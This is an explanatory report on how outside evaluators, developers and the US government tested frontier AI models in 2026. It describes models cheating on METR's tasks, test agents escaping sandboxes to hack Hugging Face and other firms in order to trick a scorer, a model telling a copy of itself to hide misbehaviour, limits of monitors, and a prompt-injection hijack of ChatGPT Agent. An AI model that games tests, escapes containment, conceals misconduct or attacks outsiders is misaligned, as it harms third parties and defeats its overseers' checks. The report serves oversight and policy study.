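For the June assessment, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, which let its software send prompts to OpenAI's servers and receive answers. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. This was much better than ARC's access to GPT-4, although METR does not list being able to train the model further.

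METR used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The suite contains more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. A horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

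The method needs a clear record of successes and failures, which was hard to obtain for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

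METR then calculated the horizon under three different rules for the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

These results differ mostly on long tasks. If β is set to 1 for illustration, the three horizons imply success rates of 92%, 99% and almost 100% on a one-hour task, and 32%, 75% and 92% on a 24-hour task. A suite whose longest tasks take a person about a day has few tasks long enough to show which is right.

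METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. The standard rule treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have completed honestly if it had tried, which lowers the estimate. But 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. Counting known cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do and produces a figure far beyond the task lengths that the suite can measure.

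Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them may also have biased the result. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of the discarded attempts anyway, and the remaining ones make it look more capable than it is.

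More attempts on the same tasks would not settle the matter, because the model could keep cheating. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluators would need tasks with fewer loopholes, or instructions that reliably get the model to work within the rules.

### What a release decision could draw from it

OpenAI could not use the time horizon to establish how GPT-5.6 Sol compared with its rivals, because the ranking depended on whether cheating counted as success. Under METR's standard rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer pointed out. If cheating had counted as success, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

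METR still assessed the danger that the horizon is supposed to help measure. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. METR based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR was largely interpreting the company's evidence and had no strong measurement of its own to add.

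The finding that the model cheats is more useful for a release decision than the time-horizon estimate, and it doesn't depend on that estimate. Customers who use automated tests to check software the model writes should expect the model to cheat on those tests sometimes. OpenAI could respond with further training, better monitoring or a warning to customers.

OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring. It argued that the bad behaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, so the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring and its practice of not training the model on its chain of thought, since such training would give the model a reason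 to hide its intentions there.

Catching a clumsy model is only weak evidence that the same monitors would catch a careful one. METR said that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that an ordinary pre-deployment test can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour better. To tell the difference, evaluators need access to the company's internal systems, so that they can see how it trained the model and what its monitors recorded.

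### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", committing the company to host outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day to match the commitment. Both companies had already tried something similar on a small scale. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October METR reported on a three-week exercise that one of its employees carried out at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

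Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it still has a commercial incentive to maintain its partnership with Anthropic.

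That update, on 15 October, announced a more convincing arrangement, under which six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

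METR will publish its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may then say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a large improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have let OpenAI block a conclusion. The agreement seems to have taken some bargaining, since Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared for their trade secrets.

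Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier for now. The outside reviewer for biological weapons, one of the gravest risks, therefore still needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access after the review.

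### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them "deep access", which may include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on the scope of its assessment, and these scopes are narrow.

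Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

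METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet agreed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publicly share its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027. Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff.

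In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz says these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their projects are worthwhile. But the engagements are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also describes Goodfire's role as close to ordinary contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

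Employees may also be afraid to speak openly to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, contractual access to staff will be less useful to evaluators than it appears.

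### The case for private hosts

Private evaluators can move faster than legislatures. METR had six people working inside Anthropic within about five weeks of Amodei's essay. Private evaluators can also set their own pay, which helps them compete with developers for specialists. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. Because METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, it can compare companies that see little of one another's practices.

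The company under test chooses the tester and can decline to invite it back, but METR's record suggests that this doesn't always produce a favorable verdict. Anthropic argued in its risk report of February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It shared non-public material with METR for a review of that report. METR (2026) published the review in May and found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access.

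That is good evidence about METR and Anthropic, but other evaluators and developers may behave differently. METR has donors, and developers benefit from being associated with its reputation. A smaller evaluator that relies on fees would take a greater risk by publishing the same verdict. A company that controls the scope of an evaluation can also limit what the evaluator finds without dismissing it. Even if METR reports honestly on OpenAI's largest training run, readers may be reassured about parts of the company that METR never examined.

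The team's size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave whole areas unreviewed. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them. A more important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

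### Proposed remedies

Paying evaluators through a common fund financed by developers would help those that now rely on fees from the companies they test. It would help METR less, since METR already refuses such fees and mainly needs access. If the largest contributors sat on the fund's board, they would regain much of the influence the fund was meant to remove. If contributions were voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report.

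A third party could also assign the evaluator, which would address the choice of tester more directly. A public agency or the fund could keep a list of qualified evaluators and send one to each developer for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short. But few organisations have the skills, and METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so there might be few evaluators to choose from. The agency would need enough expertise to judge the evaluators, and protection against lobbying over who gets on the list. A company's engineers may also give less help to an evaluator the company did not choose. Without a law, developers would have to agree to the scheme in advance, and any of them could later withdraw.

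A legal safe harbour for good-faith testing would help researchers who have no contract with the developer. A developer's terms of service may forbid prompts that a safety test requires, so a tester who finds a weakness can lose an account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour would prevent that if the tester followed set rules, such as reporting the weakness privately before publishing it. It is hard to write these rules without also protecting malicious users. The rules also have to limit harm to outsiders, as shown by the tests at UK AISI and Irregular that went beyond their boundaries in 2026. A safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models, so it mostly helps after launch.

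Protection could extend to evaluators under contract and to the employees who talk to them. OpenAI's published terms allow a tester to disclose what the law requires. If a statute required evaluators to report a serious danger to a named authority, that exception would let them do so without breaking their agreement, even when the company objected to publication. The statute would have to define "serious" narrowly enough that developers didn't respond by showing evaluators less. Companies that admit evaluators voluntarily could stop admitting them, so a duty to report works best if companies are also required to give access.

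## Test environments that reached real systems in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models in hacking tests attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The hosts included a developer (OpenAI), a private contractor (Irregular) and a government body (UK AISI). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran with reduced safeguards, so the environment itself had to prevent harm. The host of such an environment has to keep the model inside it, monitor what the model does, tell it what is off limits, and warn anyone it harms.

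### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI itself hosted the most damaging test, ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It intended each agent (a running copy of a model with tools) to work alone and without internet access.

From 8 July, agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent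 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of whom joined the attack.

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the models could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They believed the scorer checked how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

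OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a shared software service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know what the other team had seen in May.

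Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July, nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

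The network limits failed, but better monitoring might have contained the damage. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with this incident in mind. The tasks also made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had very large budgets for reasoning and little training in when to give up.

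OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, without payment, and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. They looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff missed the warnings. METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

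### The tests run with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation from Irregular's test environment or while interacting with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company, in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

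Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for its target. Neither company monitored the tests closely enough to notice, and the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months.

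Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three victims. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the unreleased model, which stopped when it worked out that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs that model continued after recognising in its reasoning that the system was real.

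Other developers had used Irregular's tests too. For one scenario, Irregular had invented a company whose name turned out to match a real web domain, and models from more than one developer attacked the real site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that this had happened with OpenAI's models. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A source told Mann that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google's case became public last. Gemini had hacked three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026).

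The companies gave different explanations. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the main fault was in how the companies divided their duties. The developer wrote instructions for a sealed environment, the contractor supplied one with internet access, and neither made sure that the instructions matched the environment.

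Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its tests typically must be finished in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs. Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

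### UK AISI's runs on the open internet

UK AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. From 25 to 28 July, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

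Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, which is a much higher rate than Irregular's. The two rates come from different tests, and UK AISI's runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. Still, a high rate is unsurprising, because the agents had an open internet connection and incomplete instructions. The institute had told them which networks to attack and had named some systems as off limits, but it had not told them what they could do on the wider internet.

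In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

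Some tasks were also misconfigured, so agents saw no way to solve them within the rules. This was only part of the cause, because agents also broke the rules in some correctly configured runs. The institute conceded that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

### What the hosts changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI has also separated its test machines further from the internet, so that one failed barrier should no longer let a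 model out. It paused some training to do this work. Anthropic also halted training for a time, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its contractors.

UK AISI used to allow internet access in these cyber-range tests by default, but staff must now justify it each time. The institute is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck invented names before every run. UK AISI and Anthropic both planned independent reviews by METR.

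Monitoring will be the hardest of these changes to get right. A hacking test consists of suspicious behaviour, and Irregular reports that ordinary security tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do. The monitor has to detect an attack on the wrong target among thousands of attacks on the right one. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

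### Liability and the duty to notify

In August it was unclear whether police or regulators had opened investigations into the tests at Irregular, or whether any victim would sue. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both depend largely on what a person knew or intended. Nobody at OpenAI or Irregular appears to have wanted a model to enter a third party's system, and a court can't try the model. A host that kept running the same test after such an incident would find it harder to claim that it didn't know the risk.

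A negligence claim is more promising for a victim, because it requires carelessness and foreseeable harm but not intent. OpenAI had seen its agents break the limits weeks before the attack. UK AISI began its open-internet runs four days after OpenAI publicly announced what its agents had done, so it would have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. But a victim also has to prove a loss, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial damage. If a developer and a contractor share a test, their contract can settle which of them bears the cost, but it can't stop an outsider from suing either one.

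The victim also needs evidence, but the party that caused the harm holds most of it, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out. In Anthropic's case, no one examined the record until another company's disclosure prompted a review. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, notes that nothing guarantees another laboratory would conduct such a review.

Existing notification rules don't close this gap. Data-breach laws usually make the organisation that held the data responsible for reporting a breach. Under EU and British rules, it generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. A company that hasn't noticed the intruder can't report the breach until the host tells it. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies write notice duties into their contracts with AI suppliers, but a victim that a model finds by chance may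 have no contract with anyone involved. According to the SANS Institute, the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and promptly inform those affected. This could help if hosts had to report to it, but a voluntary exchange would receive reports mostly from hosts that already disclose incidents.

UK AISI, a government host, has a better record on disclosure than Irregular, a private one. It named the models, counted the actions and gave the times, and it had no paying customers whose announcements it had to wait for. It also noticed within days that the models had reached real systems. But being a government body did not help it contain them. People can sue the British government for negligence much as they can sue a company, whereas the US government keeps immunity for many decisions that involve policy judgement, which might include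 the choice to run a realistic test. A government host also takes on a diplomatic risk, because a foreign company that its test breaks into may see the breach as a state attack.

### Sealed or live

Irregular and UK AISI both defend giving models live internet access in tests because real attackers have it. Attackers download tools, look things up and deceive people, and a model in a sealed range can do little of this. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports Irregular's view that full tests of hacking ability need internet access. By this argument, a sealed test elicits a model's abilities poorly, and the public might discover the error only after release. UK AISI's runs with internet access were the first in which it had seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way without specific instructions to do so.

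The case for sealing test environments is that the people at risk never agreed to take part. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was doing unpaid safety work for a test without knowing it. Anthropic now thinks that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in, even if they contain nothing valuable, because a capable agent is itself a threat. Sealing an environment is also harder than it sounds. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents but still let them install software, and that small opening was enough for them to get around the isolation.

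Clearer instructions would reduce the risk. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and tools its models have in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But a criminal who stole the model's weights would leave those instructions out, so a test that includes them is a somewhat less accurate measure of what the criminal could do with the model.

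Many tests don't need the whole internet. If a model needs tools, the host can put copies of them inside the range or allow connections to a short list of sites, with a monitor that can cut the connection. UK AISI said it opened its network to let agents download tools, so this setup would preserve most of the realism it wanted. It would not show whether a model can talk a stranger into approving malicious code. To test that, the host could recruit people who agree to be targets, much as companies test their own staff with fake phishing emails. Volunteers who expect an attack are more suspicious than ordinary users, so the result would probably understate the danger.

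## The US Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the US. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Like UK AISI, CAISI needs the developers' consent. It has a much smaller budget than UK AISI, and its leadership and reporting lines changed repeatedly in 2026.

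### The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

For about fifteen months the US government could demand the results of some safety tests. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section of the act allows the president to demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

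Biden's order applied this power to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly five times outside estimates of what GPT-4 used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A company above the threshold had to report to the Commerce Department its training plans, its measures to protect the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

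The duty covered a company's own results. It did not let officials examine a model themselves or delay a release. But answering was mandatory, whereas a company can decline a voluntary test. Critics, including some Republicans in Congress, thought the order stretched a law that Congress had written with factories and raw materials in mind.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. Congress had passed nothing to replace it. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that no federal law gave the government broad authority over the development or use of AI.

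### From safety institute to CAISI

The voluntary part of Biden's policy survived. His administration had created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and in August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST called them the first agreements of their kind between the government and the industry. Within months, the institute and UK AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

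In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. People expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models. Its remit narrowed, however. Its mission, as published by NIST, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI also studies how models affect their users' beliefs, which is not on the American list.

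On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, so it now had agreements with five large developers, not including Meta. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering preclearance for new models. The companies may have preferred agreements they could help write over preclearance.

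By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

### What the agreements provide

The agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, but this doesn't establish that CAISI is entitled to such a version each time.

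Specialists from other agencies can join the tests. They give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

NIST needs this help because its own expertise is mostly in measurement. If a model explains how to process plutonium, a machine-learning engineer can't tell whether the explanation would work. A weapons scientist can, but may not be allowed to discuss it with the developer. The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, had already agreed to test models jointly with NIST, according to its *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

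The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where scientists can ask the model classified questions. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, and the National Security Agency leads the classified ones under Executive Order 14409. A developer's agreement with CAISI can therefore lead to tests by officials whose findings CAISI could not publish.

Developers hear about weaknesses and can fix them, which NIST describes as "voluntary product improvements". Some of the work is closer to joint research than to inspection. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop test methods, datasets and workflows with the government. Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI on the same day. Its engineers know how their products fail in use, so the methods should improve. But a developer that helped build a dataset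 knows what is in it, so CAISI would still need private questions to judge Microsoft's own models.

### Legal form and confidentiality

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which set out what each side intends to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding, which would make them weaker than the contracts that private evaluators sign. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs". NIST and Microsoft call the newer deals "agreements", and the texts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed anything binding.

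They could have signed cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which let a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to joint research with an outside partner. CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST also normally required one from members of the safety institute's research consortium, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). However, the consortium worked on shared guidelines, and membership did not give the institute access to unreleased models.

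The choice of form affects what outsiders can find out. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. This exemption would probably cover a technical document that OpenAI gave CAISI. It covers a test score less clearly, because CAISI's own staff produced the score.

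A CRADA closes most of that gap. It lets the agency withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had the company supplied them. A developer worried about leaks therefore has good reason to ask for one. Under a memorandum, the developer can still rely on the ordinary exemptions and on a criminal law that prohibits federal employees from revealing trade secrets.

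A CRADA would do less to secure CAISI's access. It binds both parties while it lasts, but usually lets either leave at short notice.

### What a developer can refuse

No developer has to sign an agreement with CAISI. On the day of the May announcement, Ball and Frazier argued that the administration lacked the authority to make vetting compulsory. Dean Ball had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, so he was hardly an opponent of the administration. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a voluntary system built on the existing tools of CAISI and of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

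CAISI also can't delay a release. If its staff found a grave danger a week before launch, they could only tell the developer and alert other agencies. One of those agencies might find a law it could use, as happened in June 2026 with export controls.

CAISI does not have to publish its evaluation results either. NIST's description of the centre's mission, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluations among its tasks but does not commit it to publishing the results. A developer can therefore release a model that did badly in CAISI's tests without the public learning about the results.

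The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts CAISI's testing with car safety testing. Government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. They can buy the cars from a dealer. CAISI can likewise buy access to a model already on sale, but before release it can test only what the developer chooses to give it.

### The 2025 work with OpenAI

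The best public evidence that the agreements improve products comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks in a user's accounts. CAISI received early access so its staff could learn how the system was built. They attacked the released version in July 2025.

CAISI's researchers found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The researchers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI reported the problem at once, and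 OpenAI fixed it within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

A team with expertise only in conventional software security, or only in AI, might well have missed this. CAISI's staff had both, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. But the product was already on the market when they attacked it, so the case shows the value of access after release more than of testing before it.

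UK AISI started its part of the work earlier, in May 2025. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave them helpful-only models, prototypes of safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the rest separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.

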